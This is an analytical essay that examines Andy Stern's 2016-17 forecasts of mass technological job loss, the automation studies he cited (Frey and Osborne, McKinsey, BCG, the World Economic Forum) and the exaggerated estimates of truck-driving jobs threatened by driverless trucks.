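# Andy Stern's forecast that technology will eliminate large numbers of jobs

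## What Stern predicted and how he argued for it

Andy Stern is an American labour leader who was president of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) from 1996 to 2010. He later became known for warning that technology would eliminate jobs on a scale the United States was not prepared for. The SEIU represents janitors, home-care and child-care workers, security guards and public employees, and had about 2.2 million members when he left. In *Moving towards a universal basic income*, an extract from his book published on the World Bank's blog, Stern explained that he resigned because the economy was changing so fast that he could no longer see where it, or the labour movement, was heading. Unions were also shrinking. In *Andy Stern spent his career organizing workers*, an October 2016 Vox interview, he told Sean Illing that membership had fallen from one worker in three when he started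 to one in 16. He became a senior fellow at Columbia University and spent about four years asking executives, economists, futurists, investment bankers and workers what they thought would happen to jobs. This led to *Raising the Floor*, which he wrote with Lee Kravitz and published in June 2016. The book makes the case for a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to every adult, which Stern set at $1,000 a month.

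By his own account, Stern arrived at his forecast before he settled on basic income as a remedy. One of his early interviews was with Andy Grove of the chip maker Intel, who had written about "strategic inflection points", dramatic changes that a company or country tends at first to deny. Stern came to think that America had reached one in its labour market. In a talk at Cornell's school of industrial and labor relations in autumn 2016, he recalled concluding that a "technological tsunami of labor disruption" was on its way and having no idea what to do about it until his research assistant handed him a 12-page syllabus on basic income. If so, he did not devise the forecast to promote basic income, but he was promoting it from mid-2016 on and made most of his public predictions while doing so.

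### Tasks, jobs and total employment

Stern and his interviewers often failed to distinguish between the automation of tasks, displacement, and net job loss. A task is one activity within a job, such as steering a truck or securing its load, and a machine can take over a task without eliminating the job. Displacement is the loss of particular jobs to a technology, not counting any new jobs created. Net job loss is the number of jobs lost minus the number created over the same period, and only net job loss leaves a country with fewer jobs.

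One of Stern's examples was Honeywell. When Dave Cote took over as chief executive, the company had about 1,000 people in human resources. By 2016 it had 300, and Cote expected to go below 100, mainly because employees could look up online what they used to ask a person. Software took over some of the department's tasks, and several hundred positions disappeared, but whether the country ended up with fewer jobs depends on what Honeywell, its shareholders and its customers did with the money they saved. Stern did not discuss this.

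Economists who doubt forecasts like his mostly dispute that last step. Jason Furman, formerly President Obama's chief economist, argued against Stern in Intelligence Squared U.S.'s March 2017 debate, *The Universal Basic Income is the Safety Net of the Future*. Furman said that 70 percent of Americans worked on farms in the nineteenth century. Less than 2 percent of the population can now feed the country, yet unemployment in 2017 was a little below 5 percent, about where it had been in 1900. New kinds of work had replaced the lost farm jobs. Autor (2021), a labour economist at MIT, reports that about 63 percent of the jobs Americans held in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labour movement, says growth in other sectors can more than make up for lost jobs, but only as long as total spending in the economy holds up.

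The share of tasks that computers can do is also an unreliable guide to the share of jobs that will disappear. Stern told the Cornell audience that, according to the McKinsey Global Institute, computers could already do 45 percent of the tasks workers perform, and artificial intelligence another 13 percent. In *We're About to Live in a World of Economic Hunger Games*, a column for Time, Foroohar (2016) wrote that he expected at least 58 percent of *jobs* to be automated, which looks like the sum of those two figures. According to the think tank Policy Network, McKinsey estimated that about 5 percent of jobs were at high risk.

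### The claims and their dates

Stern made most of his general claims about employment in the about nine months between the book's publication and the debate with Furman. Besides the Cornell talk and the Vox interview, he spoke to BuzzFeed News and to Kuttner (2016), co-editor of the *American Prospect*, and wrote a short piece for the Aspen Institute (2016).

| Date | Claim | Deadline | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
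| June 2016 | "Fewer overall jobs", perhaps by tens of millions | None | Stern, book extract |
| June 2016 | Elimination of jobs "much larger" than in the industrial revolution | None | BuzzFeed News |
| June 2016 | People will have work, but not "reliable jobs or incomes" | None | Kuttner |
| Summer 2016 | "Massive job and economic damage" | 2025 and 2033, from estimates he cited | Aspen Institute |
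| Autumn 2016 | A "reasonable chance" of large losses | None | Cornell ILR School |
| October 2016 | 5 million jobs eliminated | End of the decade | Illing |
| October 2016 | An economy with "far fewer jobs", particularly middle-class ones | None | Illing |
| March 2017 | Massive disruption, and not enough work | Within 20 years, a date he took from technologists | Intelligence Squared U.S. |

Stern's forecast of 5 million lost jobs is the only claim with both its own number and a near date, and he hedged it by saying "we could very well see" losses of that size. He did not say which country he meant or whether he was subtracting new jobs. The book's figure is at least four times as large and has no date. Stern qualified it by explaining that some jobs would remain in a "jobless future", and he expected these to be either very well paid and secure, or contingent and part-time.

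These are different forecasts. The comparison with the industrial revolution, taken literally, predicts displacement, in which jobs disappear but new ones eventually replace them. Stern told Kuttner that industrialisation had also brought "a horrible transition" before things improved, and he said in the debate that every technological revolution destroys jobs well before the new ones emerge. But he told Illing that the transition would lead to an economy with far fewer jobs, which is a net loss with no recovery in sight. His remark about unreliable jobs and incomes is a third forecast, which could come true even if everyone were employed. In the Aspen piece he left the matter open, writing that the damage would come "either in transition or in the long run". A forecast this broad is hard to refute, and it would be a mistake to test only its most extreme or its mildest version.

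Stern expected job losses in office work as well as manual work. He told BuzzFeed News that financial analysts, bookkeepers, accountants, and real-estate and financial agents were people "who will be replaced", and he doubted that a public programme of construction and elder care would suit them. He did not say how many would be replaced or when. He called driverless trucks the "tipping point" and expected companies to deploy them within five to six years.

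Some of the more striking figures in the coverage are the journalists' wording rather than Stern's. Illing wrote, in the introduction to an interview with Stern, that driverless trucks might arrive at scale in "as soon as five years", and Stern gives nearly the same estimate in the interview itself. Foroohar paraphrases Stern as predicting unemployment of 20 percent or so and a transition lasting "15 years or so". He may well have said both to her, but she does not quote him directly on either.

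### From company decisions to a coming storm

Stern starts by arguing that companies adopt labour-saving technology because it is profitable, without waiting for the public to make up its mind. At Cornell, he said that buying a driverless car is a personal decision, while running driverless trucks is a business decision. One of his sources was Steven Berkenfeld, a managing director at Barclays who shared the stage with him that evening. Stern said that entrepreneurs pitched Berkenfeld new ideas every week, and that the key component was how to employ fewer people. This is the best-supported part of Stern's case, and Furman did not dispute it, saying he too expected "a lot of disruption". But it supports only the claim that workers will be displaced.

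He also thought the technology was arriving faster than experts had expected. His examples were driverless cars in cities, a chatbot that had convinced judges it was a teenager, and a computer's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol. He wrongly credited the Go victory to IBM's Watson instead of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo. He also gave two different dates for when a machine was predicted to pass as human, 2029 in one interview and 2025 at Cornell. AlphaGo's win did surprise experts, but it is evidence of how quickly machines take over tasks, and only indirectly of how many jobs an economy creates in the meantime.

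Stern based his forecast of fewer jobs overall on a claim about growth. When twentieth-century politicians said the economy was growing, they meant that productivity, wages and employment were rising together. In this century, he told the Cornell audience, output and productivity can rise with "no job growth or no wage growth". The claim about wages has good support. MIT (2020), the final report of a task force on work, says that productivity and wages began to diverge for most US workers about four decades earlier. According to the report, technology alone does not explain the split, because most industrialised countries went through similar digitalisation and their labour markets fared better.

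The half of Stern's claim about jobs was weak even when he made it. Jared Bernstein, Furman's debating partner and a former economic adviser to Vice President Biden, noted that the economy was adding an average of 200,000 jobs a month, and Furman called it the longest streak of job creation in the country's history. Stern knew about the streak, and complained to BuzzFeed News about economists and journalists who answered people's anger with news of another month of job growth. He replied that the new jobs were bad. At Cornell he said that 80 percent of them were low-wage, and that every job added since 2007 was in "alternative employment" such as contract, part-time or agency work. Even if those figures are right, they are about the quality of jobs and don't support a forecast about their number.

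Stern relied mostly on outside estimates from Oxford University, Boston Consulting Group, McKinsey and the World Economic Forum, organisations he described in the Aspen piece as "not known for hyperbole". The best known of their figures, Oxford's 47 percent of US jobs, is an estimate of what machines could do, but Stern described it inconsistently. He said at Cornell that those jobs were "at risk", wrote in the Aspen piece that Oxford had "predicted the loss" of them, and said in the debate that they "will be lost".

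Stern compared the threat to jobs to a hurricane warning. If forecasters warned that a hurricane as powerful as Sandy, which struck New York in 2012, was about to flood all of Manhattan, people could object that the forecasters were wrong last time or that nothing like it had ever happened. Or they could leave town, put up sandbags, or at least buy supplies. Stern said that businesses and armies routinely plan for scenarios, but the country had no plan for losing large numbers of jobs.

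In its simplest form, this step does not require the forecast to be probable. If the losses have probability *p*, and preparing would avert harm *H* at cost *C*, then preparing is worthwhile whenever *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, so *p* can be small when *C* is small. This reasoning supports Stern's mildest proposal. He told the Cornell audience that he wanted a plan for America and hoped it would never be used. Drafting such a plan costs little, and even a one-in-twenty chance of losing tens of millions of jobs would justify it. Furman might not have objected. When a member of the debate audience asked what he would do if automation brought depression-level unemployment in 25 years, he joked that he would let the robots design the basic income. His disagreement was about the next couple of decades, for which he preferred to prepare people through education.

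But Stern was also asking for the payments themselves, which cost the same whether or not the jobs disappear. Here *C* is large, so the mere possibility of job losses is not enough to justify the payments. Either the losses have to be likely, or the payments have to be worth making anyway. Stern also argued that they were worth making because they would end poverty, which does not depend on a forecast about technology. Late in the debate he suggested supplementing incomes now and introducing a full basic income "when the time comes", a compromise that depends much less on the prediction.

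The hurricane comparison also gives the forecasters more credit than they had earned. Meteorologists can check their warnings against many past storms, but predictions of mass technological unemployment have a poor track record. Furman cited a 1960 Wall Street Journal article headlined "The Robots Rise". Hurricanes also arrive within days, whereas job losses build up over years and show in monthly statistics, so a government can monitor them and prepare in stages.

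### How sure he was

For much of the Cornell talk, Stern spoke as if he did not need to be sure of his forecast. He refused to debate whether "this time is different" because, he said, "I don't know". He granted that at least as many jobs had come back after every earlier economic revolution, and he hoped that people would end up laughing at him and calling him an idiot. Similarly, he told Illing that the hope that displaced workers would find new jobs was "just one scenario" among several. At an Open Society event that the Heron Foundation reported on, he only asked whether jobs "as we know them" would end in 20 or 30 years.

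Yet later that evening at Cornell, in answer to a question about immigration, he said, "There's not going to be any jobs!" He was talking about the low-paid work that immigrants have often done, on farms and in restaurants, which narrows the claim a little. Berkenfeld corrected him almost at once. He said that technology removes perhaps 5 percent of a job's work one year and 10 percent the next, rather than simply abolishing the job, so it is better to think in terms of activities. Stern agreed, spoke of "a downward pressure on employment", and added that there would always be human-resources staff, but fewer and fewer of them. It seems fairer to judge his forecast by this corrected version.

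Other firm statements are harder to set aside. At a San Francisco conference in October 2016, Stern compared what was coming to Hurricane Matthew and called it "very disruptive potentially", according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Labor, tech leaders discuss impact of machines on jobs* (2016). He then ruled out the idea that education or the market would solve the problem, "because they won't". He could not know that if he did not know whether the jobs would come back. By March 2017 he had also taken a position on whether history would repeat itself, which he had earlier refused to do. "I do think this time is different," he said in the debate, because the facts were "entirely different". Bernstein objected that Stern could not reject economists' predictions and then make his own. This is a good objection to Stern's claim that night that there would be work but "it's just not going to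 be enough of it". It is much weaker against his position at Cornell, where he wanted a contingency plan.

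## The studies and business leaders he relied on

Stern answered economists who doubted him by saying that the numbers were not his own. He told the Cornell ILR School audience that they came from "reputable research, by the same people that advise companies and countries". The numbers did come from such research, but the studies measured different things. Researchers at Oxford and McKinsey estimated what machines could do. Boston Consulting Group projected how much factory work robots would take over, and the Pew Research Center collected opinions. Only the World Economic Forum had estimated net job loss, and its figure was a tiny share of employment.

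### How Frey and Osborne arrived at 47 percent

The Oxford figure comes from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013). They started by arguing that, given enough data, engineers could already automate almost any task unless it required handling irregular objects in cluttered places, creative intelligence, or social intelligence. They expected those obstacles to last at least another decade or two.

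They and a group of machine-learning researchers then labelled 70 occupations by hand, giving each a 1 if it was automatable and a 0 if not. They read each occupation's description in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database, and asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, assuming plenty of data was available. They picked only occupations they felt sure about. Physicians, lawyers, clergy and chief executives got a 0, while surveyors, judicial law clerks and cost estimators got a 1.

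Frey and Osborne used nine O\*NET measures to extend these labels to other occupations. Three concern physical work (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped working positions), two concern creativity (originality and knowledge of fine arts), and four concern social skill (perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others). Most rate the level of ability a job demands. For example, screwing in a light bulb takes a low level of manual dexterity, packing oranges into crates at speed takes a medium level, and open-heart surgery takes a high level.

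A statistical model, called a Gaussian process classifier, learned from the 70 labelled occupations how the nine measures relate to the labels. For each occupation it computes a score *f* and converts it into a probability:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*))

A score of zero gives a probability of 50 percent, and a score of about 0.85 gives 70 percent. Occupations with similar measures get similar probabilities. Frey and Osborne ran the model on 702 occupations, including the original 70, so its results could contradict their labels. They had labelled surveyors automatable, but the model gave surveyors a probability of 38 percent. They had labelled managers of transport, storage and distribution not automatable, and the model gave that occupation 59 percent.

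The 702 occupations employed 138 million Americans in 2010. About 65 million of those jobs, or 47 percent, were in occupations that Frey and Osborne gave a probability of automation above 70 percent. Another 19 percent were in occupations with a probability between 30 and 70 percent, and 33 percent in occupations below that range. The famous 47 percent figure therefore depends on the cut-off they chose.

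Frey and Osborne tested the model by training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, and they repeated this a hundred times. When they compared an occupation labelled automatable with one labelled not automatable, the model ranked the first higher about 89 percent of the time. This is a good result, but it only measures how well the model reproduces the experts' opinions. If the experts were wrong about what machines could do, the model would repeat their mistake across 702 occupations. Frey and Osborne acknowledged that nobody can check the true answer for an occupation until someone has automated it.

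Stern's Aspen Institute piece gave 2033 as the date by which the 47 percent would be lost, but the study contains no such prediction. Frey and Osborne wrote of "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and 2033 is the far end of that range, counted from publication. They also wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They left out wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance, and they considered only jobs that existed in 2010, so they could not count new ones. Their 47 percent is an estimate of technical automation potential, not of displacement or net job loss.

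Still, Stern's misreading was partly due to Frey and Osborne's own wording. They wrote that legal writing and truck driving "will soon be automated", and that computers were likely to replace workers in high-probability occupations "relatively soon". A reader who read those passages but skipped the limitations could easily mistake the paper for a forecast.

The figure also depends on treating everyone in an occupation as if they did the same work. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, used a survey in which workers described what they did at work. People with the same job title often do different things. For example, Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98 percent probability of automation, but only about a quarter of them did their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. Using the same 70 percent cut-off, Arntz and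 her colleagues put 9 percent of jobs at high risk, both in the United States and on average across 21 OECD countries.

Frey and Osborne later objected that this estimate relied partly on characteristics of the workers, such as their education, which do not affect whether a machine can do the job. That seems a fair criticism. But Arntz and her colleagues had built on Frey and Osborne's own judgments about what machines could do. The gap between 9 and 47 percent therefore comes mostly from how each team went from tasks to whole jobs, and neither figure is very informative without an explanation of its method.

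Some parts of Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations have also held up better than others. They thought low-wage work was the most exposed and creative work the least, and gave software application developers a 4.2 percent probability of automation. In *AI Will Reshape More Jobs Than It Replaces*, a Boston Consulting Group analysis, Emerson, Kropp and colleagues (2026) write that AI has "largely mastered the domain of coding", although they think engineers are still needed for design and judgment. In a reappraisal a decade after their study, Frey and Osborne accepted that generative AI had weakened some of the creative and social obstacles to automation. Stern did better than Frey and Osborne on financial analysts. He expected them to be replaced, while the study gave them only a 23 percent probability of automation. Emerson and colleagues now put some financial-analyst roles in the group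 where AI is most likely to eliminate jobs.

### Why 45 percent of tasks is not 45 percent of jobs

McKinsey's researchers warned against converting shares of work activities into shares of jobs, as was later done with Stern's figures. In *Four fundamentals of workplace automation*, a McKinsey Quarterly article, Chui, Manyika and Miremadi (2015) called a focus on occupations "misleading". They divided US work into about 2,000 activities and checked which of 18 capabilities, such as fine motor skills, sensing emotions or producing language, each activity required. Technology already demonstrated at the time could handle 45 percent of activities, and another 13 percent if machines came to understand language as well as the median person.

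The sum is 58 percent, which Foroohar reported as a share of jobs. McKinsey estimated that existing technology could fully automate fewer than 5 percent of occupations, though about 60 percent could have at least 30 percent of their activities automated. Chui and his colleagues had no definite view on how fast this would happen. Stern said in the Aspen piece that McKinsey predicted "an elimination" of 45 percent of tasks.

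Partridge (2016) observed in *Money for Nothing*, an article published by Columbia Business School, that McKinsey's 45 percent roughly matched Oxford's 47. The resemblance is a coincidence, because Oxford's Frey and Osborne had asked whether machines could do every task in an occupation, and McKinsey's answer to that question was under 5 percent. The Oxford team was looking further ahead, which may explain part of the difference. But the two studies don't corroborate each other, and Stern was wrong to treat them as independent forecasts of the same outcome.

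The share of tasks that software takes over can differ from the share of jobs lost, as with mortgage-loan officers, one of McKinsey's examples. Suppose a bank has 100 loan officers and each loan takes an officer ten hours. Software takes over 4.5 hours of paperwork, or 45 percent of the work.

- If the bank makes the same number of loans as before, it needs 55 officers, and 45 jobs disappear.
- If lower costs let it make 30 percent more loans, it needs 55 × 1.3 = 71.5 officers, and about 28 jobs disappear.
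- If the officers also spend two extra hours per loan advising customers, each loan takes 7.5 hours. The bank then needs 75 × 1.3 = 97.5 officers, and two or three jobs disappear.

If software takes over a share *a* of the work and output grows by *g*, the number of workers changes by a factor of (1 − *a*)(1 + *g*). With *a* at 45 percent and no new duties, lending would have to grow by 82 percent to save every job, which would be difficult for most businesses. So Stern was right to think that many people could lose their jobs if tasks were automated on a large scale. But he could not work out how many from McKinsey's 45 percent, and even the bank's losses are displacement, not net job loss.

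Emerson and colleagues attempted a similar calculation for the whole United States. They estimated how much of each role AI could automate, judged whether it would replace or assist workers, and then adjusted for growth in demand. They found that AI could automate an average of 40 percent of a role, but they put only 10 to 15 percent of jobs at risk of elimination, five or more years from now. That is roughly 16 to 25 million jobs, similar to the "tens of millions" in Stern's book. Like the bank example, the estimate is not a forecast of unemployment, and it leaves out the wider economy.

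McKinsey still distinguishes between work that could be automated and jobs that will be lost. McKinsey Global Institute's *Agents, robots, and us* estimates that 57 percent of US work hours could be automated, close to what the 2015 article had expected once machines mastered language, but describes the figure as "not a forecast of job losses". Lichtenberg (2025), in *McKinsey explains why AI won’t take your job*, reported it for Fortune as a theoretical figure. Time's 58 percent had overstated the threat to jobs, but Fortune's headline is too reassuring, since McKinsey's researchers left open whether enough new work would appear for the people AI displaced.

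### Estimates for 2020 and 2025

Stern's most serious misquotation is of Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Directly after the sentence about Oxford and US jobs, he writes in his Aspen piece that BCG "estimated up to 25 percent by 2025". In its announcement, which Robohub reposted as *Takeoff in robotics will power the next productivity surge in manufacturing* (2015), BCG projected that robots would perform nearly 25 percent of manufacturing tasks worldwide by 2025, up from around 10 percent.

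Unlike the Oxford and McKinsey figures, this was an estimate of what companies would do. BCG said its analysts reviewed the tasks in 21 industries across 25 exporting economies and calculated the costs of five common robot setups. They assumed that manufacturers would start investing heavily once a robot cost 15 percent less than a worker. US carmakers had already passed that point in spot welding, at about $8 an hour for a robot and $25 for a person.

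Manufacturing, however, employed only about one American worker in twelve. Even if US factories had followed the worldwide projection and each additional automated task had eliminated a proportionate number of jobs, the loss would have been 15 percent of a twelfth, or a little over 1 percent of US employment. Carrier Management (2015) applies the 25 percent only to tasks that machines can do, which would make the loss smaller still. BCG's Hal Sirkin did expect fewer factory workers, though better-paid ones. Stern may have picked up the error from someone else. A Brand Minds blog post, *Jobs that will be replaced by robots in the near future*, attributes a similar version to the BBC, in which BCG predicts that up to a quarter of jobs will be lost.

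For *The Future of Jobs* (2016), the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, surveyed executives at 371 large employers. It estimated that 7.1 million jobs would disappear between 2015 and 2020 and 2 million would appear, a net loss of 5.1 million. The estimate covered 15 major economies, including the United States, China and India, with about 1.86 billion workers in total, so the net loss was less than 0.3 percent of their employment. Technology was only one of the causes the Forum considered.

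Stern's October 2016 forecast of 5 million jobs lost by the end of the decade has the same size and deadline as the Forum's estimate, so that was probably his source. If so, his most precise forecast was also by far his mildest. Five million net losses would have amounted to a serious recession in the United States alone, but would have been hard to notice across 15 economies. The Forum passage he quoted in the Aspen piece was instead about the decades it took to build training systems after earlier industrial revolutions.

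In 2014, Pew asked 1,896 experts whether robots and AI would displace more jobs than they created by 2025. Forty-eight percent said yes and 52 percent said no. Stern accurately told the Cornell audience that half of the experts envisioned that future, but he did not mention that slightly more than half disagreed. He also stressed that this was "not a small sample", but the experts had chosen to take part, so their answers are weak evidence of what experts in general believed. He presented fears of mass unemployability and a breakdown of social order as surprising things for Pew to say, when they were the fears of some respondents.

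### What executives and investors could know

Stern also trusted people who ran or financed companies. He got the idea of a strategic inflection point from Andy Grove of Intel, and he retold the story behind it at Cornell. Japanese competitors' chips were overtaking Intel's, and Grove and his colleague Gordon Moore wondered what new managers would do if the board fired them both. They concluded that the new managers would put all the money into a different chip, so they did that themselves.

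Grove's account of Intel is a good story about facing bad news but weak evidence about employment, because the threat to Intel was foreign competition and Grove's expertise was in running a chip company. His concept also gives little help in recognising a turning point as it happens, since in Stern's summary such points appear slowly and are sometimes clear only in retrospect. Someone who expects people to deny a turning point at first can take every objection as a sign of denial, whether or not a turning point has come.

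Dave Cote's account of the cuts at Honeywell is better evidence, if Stern reported it correctly, because a chief executive should know how many people work in his personnel department. Cote's claim that technology caused the cuts is less certain, because companies also shrink such departments by reorganising them or hiring outside firms, and "technology" is a more comfortable reason to give than cost-cutting.

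The Honeywell case also shows a weakness in the Oxford study that favours Stern's argument. Frey and Osborne gave human-resources managers a 0.55 percent probability of automation, among the lowest of all 702 occupations, but they were asking whether machines could do the whole job. A department can lose most of its staff without machines taking over anyone's whole job, as in the first version of the loan-officer example, where 45 people lose their jobs but the occupation still exists. Frey and Osborne said that their probabilities did not capture the automation of parts of a job, and they expected software to streamline human-resources departments.

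Steven Berkenfeld, the Barclays banker, saw many entrepreneurs promise to do more with fewer people, which is useful evidence about where investors' money was going. But entrepreneurs looking for money have an incentive to promise savings on labour, and many start-ups fail. A banker is also less likely to see the jobs that appear later in unrelated businesses. At the Open Society event covered by the Heron Foundation, Berkenfeld argued more narrowly that technology was weakening workers' ability to bargain over pay. Another speaker there, Bethany Moreton of the University of Georgia, said that past automation had left roughly as many jobs as before, but mostly worse ones.

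Berkenfeld told the Cornell audience that labour economists called people like him Luddites and expected the jobs to come back, while technologists and futurists were much more worried. He took this as a reason for concern, presumably because he thought technologists know best what is coming. Technologists do know more about what machines will be able to do, but economists have the relevant training to judge how many people employers will then want to hire, which depends on prices, demand and wages. Technologists also have an interest in making their products sound powerful, and consultants have a similar interest because companies that fear falling behind buy advice. BCG told manufacturers in its robot study that they "do not have the luxury of waiting".

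Stern's stories about IBM's Watson show the risk of a non-specialist relying on such claims. He credited Watson at Cornell with AlphaGo's victory at Go, with beating the world champions at chess and the quiz show Jeopardy!, and then with "creaming" the doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, at diagnosing lung cancer. Watson did win at Jeopardy!, but an earlier IBM machine, Deep Blue, won at chess. His account makes three separate systems, each built for one game, look like a single machine that had mastered one field after another and moved on to medicine.

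The medical claim was also wrong. The system IBM developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering suggested treatments for patients whom doctors had already diagnosed. In 2018, the health-news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described some of its recommendations as unsafe and incorrect. MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Houston, had already abandoned a separate Watson project after spending about $62 million. IBM sold much of its Watson health business in 2022.

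Other AI systems have since become useful in medicine, especially for reading scans. But the number of employed radiologists in the United States grew by about 3 percent a year between 2017 and 2024, according to the McKinsey Global Institute. The Mayo Clinic has deployed hundreds of AI models to help analyse images and has expanded its radiology staff by more than half since 2016.

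## Truck drivers and driverless trucks

Stern gave truck drivers a larger part in his argument than any other group of workers. He told BuzzFeed News in June 2016 that driverless trucks would be the "tipping point", because 3.5 million Americans drove trucks and truck driving was the most common job in 29 states. He said another 6.8 million people depended on those drivers for their living, in auto repair, insurance, petrol stations, rest stops and emergency rooms. When he spoke to Illing that October, he put the second group at 5 million. He came closest to estimating the losses when he said "Let's assume it's two or three million people", and he granted that the jobs would not disappear overnight.

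Stern told Illing that companies would deploy driverless trucks "in the next five to six years", which means by October 2022 at the latest. In his Aspen Institute piece, he wrote that they would be on the road "in the next decade".

Stern expected trucks to go driverless before cars because buying trucks is a business decision. Illing cited a Morgan Stanley estimate that autonomous technology would save the freight industry $168 billion a year, including about $70 billion from cutting staff. The staff savings are close to the total pay of the country's heavy truck drivers, the official category for people who drive tractor-trailers and other trucks of at least 26,000 pounds. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1,704,520 of them in May 2016, earning $43,590 on average, or about $74 billion in all. Even allowing for benefits and payroll taxes, savings that large would seem to require replacing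 most of the drivers. The estimate explains why companies wanted the technology, but it doesn't indicate when they would get it.

Stern's evidence on timing was thin. He pointed to Uber's purchase in August 2016 of Otto, a start-up that fitted self-driving equipment to ordinary trucks. That October an Otto truck carried about 50,000 cans of beer some 120 miles across Colorado, with a professional driver in the sleeping compartment. He also mentioned Convoy, but it was an online broker that matched loads with truckers, so it depended on human drivers. His remark to Illing that driverless trucks had already appeared "across Europe" probably refers to April 2016, when six manufacturers sent convoys to Rotterdam. The trucks behind the leader braked and accelerated with it over a wireless link, but every truck had a driver. He also cited another forecast, from an investor who expected driverless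 deliveries within five years.

### Where the 3.5 million came from

The American Trucking Associations, the industry's lobby, popularised the figure of 3.5 million drivers. It matches a category in the government's household survey that includes the self-employed and combines truck drivers with delivery drivers and "driver/sales workers", who deliver and sell goods such as bread or soft drinks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2015*, the latest employer count when Stern spoke, listed 1,678,280 heavy truck drivers, less than half his number. It listed another 826,510 drivers of light trucks and delivery vans. Highway software threatens the jobs of long-haul drivers, but not those of van drivers who carry parcels to front doors.

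The figure of 29 states comes from a map that NPR's *Planet Money* published in February 2015. The map used a similarly broad category, which NPR warned was part of the reason truck drivers ranked first. The government groups together nearly everyone who drives a truck or delivers things, but it splits some other groups, such as teachers, into several occupations. Retail sales was the largest occupation in most states under the employer survey's narrower categories. Andrew Yang nevertheless made the same argument, including the figure of 29 states, in his 2020 campaign for the Democratic presidential nomination.

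The source of the figure of 5 to 6.8 million dependent workers is harder to trace. The trucking lobby used to publish totals of around 7 million for all trucking-related jobs, including drivers. If Stern's 6.8 million was one of those totals, he counted the drivers twice. Many of the other workers also depend on trucks rather than drivers. A driverless truck still needs tyres, repairs, fuel and insurance, and would need some of these more often if it ran more miles a year. Motels and restaurants at truck stops would lose customers, but Stern gave no separate figure for them.

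His "two or three million" was therefore more than the total number of heavy truck drivers on company payrolls, unless he was also counting delivery drivers or people in the dependent businesses.

### The jobs that highway software threatens

A White House report from December 2016, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, came closest to Stern's figure. Its economists multiplied the number of people in each driving occupation by a guess at the share that automated vehicles could replace. For heavy truck drivers they guessed 80 to 100 percent, or 1.3 to 1.7 million jobs. Adding delivery, bus, taxi and self-employed drivers brought the total to between 2.2 and 3.1 million jobs "threatened or substantially altered". Jason Furman, who debated Stern three months later, chaired the council that made this calculation. He and Stern therefore disagreed less about how many driving jobs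 were exposed than about what would happen to the drivers.

In *Truck-Driving Jobs*, Gittleman and Monaco (2020) arrived at a much lower estimate of roughly 300,000 to 400,000 jobs at risk, after excluding delivery drivers and using federal data on how far trucks travel. They argued that popular accounts had misread the government's occupational categories, ignored what drivers do besides driving, and overlooked how much easier long-haul routes are to automate than local ones.

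Steve Viscelli, a sociologist who had worked as a long-haul trucker for his research, reached a similar result by another method in *Driverless?* (2018). He interviewed developers, trucking companies and drivers, divided the industry into segments, and identified those where drivers cover long distances and have few specialised duties. He counted 294,000 jobs in these segments. About 211,000 were with companies that haul full trailers for one customer at a time, where pay is poor and many people quit. The other 83,000 were at parcel companies and carriers that combine small shipments, and included some of the best jobs in trucking.

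Mohan and Vaishnav (2022), in *Impact of automation on long haul trucking operator-hours in the United States*, estimated how many working hours automation could replace. They used a federal survey of freight shipments and assumed that software would drive the highway stretch while people drove at each end. If the software worked in all weather, it could take over up to 94 percent of long-haul driving hours, equivalent to about 500,000 jobs. If it worked only in the southern states where most companies were testing, the share fell to about 10 percent. The range seems more useful than either figure because it shows how much the estimate depends on whether the software can handle rain and snow.

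All three later estimates are still of how many jobs could technically be automated. They suggest that Stern's number was too high by a factor of four or more, but losing 300,000 jobs would still be serious for the people who held them.

Drivers also inspect the truck, couple trailers, secure loads, refuel, stop at weigh stations, handle paperwork and sometimes unload. Federal rules require them to set out warning triangles after a breakdown, which a truck with nobody aboard cannot do. In December 2024 regulators refused to let companies use flashing beacons on the cab instead. They granted Aurora, the leading developer, a waiver in October 2025.

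One answer is to build transfer hubs beside the highway. A local driver brings the trailer to a hub, a driverless truck hauls it to another hub hundreds of miles away, and a second local driver delivers it. Suppose a load spends ten hours on the highway and needs an hour and a half of human work at each end. That takes 13 hours of drivers' time today, but would take four with hubs, including an extra half-hour for each handover. Unless cheaper trucking more than tripled freight on such routes, the new local jobs would replace only some of the old ones. Viscelli thought growth in freight and home delivery might make up the loss, but feared that the local jobs would be low-paid and go to nominally self-employed drivers, as at many American ports. Mohan and Vaishnav doubted that short-haul work could replace the lost jobs.

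Hubs may also be temporary. In Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026), McLane, a food distributor and Aurora customer, welcomed a division of labour in which its drivers keep "the critical last mile". But Aurora expected most of its 2026 revenue to come from trips between customers' own facilities. It was also preparing its trucks to drive inside customers' yards and had begun supervised tests of refuelling and weigh stations. If Aurora succeeds, fewer local drivers will be needed to collect trailers.

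### What became of the trucks

Waymo, Google's self-driving company, sued Uber in 2017, accusing Otto's co-founder of taking trade secrets. They settled in February 2018, with Waymo receiving Uber shares worth about $245 million. Uber closed the truck programme that July. Convoy shut down in October 2023, during a slump in freight.

Several more serious contenders also failed. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, calls the industry of the early 2020s "a graveyard of failed startups and R&D projects". Starsky Robotics closed in 2020, and Waymo shelved its own trucks in 2023. In December 2021, TuSimple sent a truck about 80 miles through Arizona with nobody aboard, but it later gave up its American business. That trip fell within Stern's five to six years, so he was right if a demonstration counts as deployment. But he was plainly talking about commercial use, which took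 eight and a half years.

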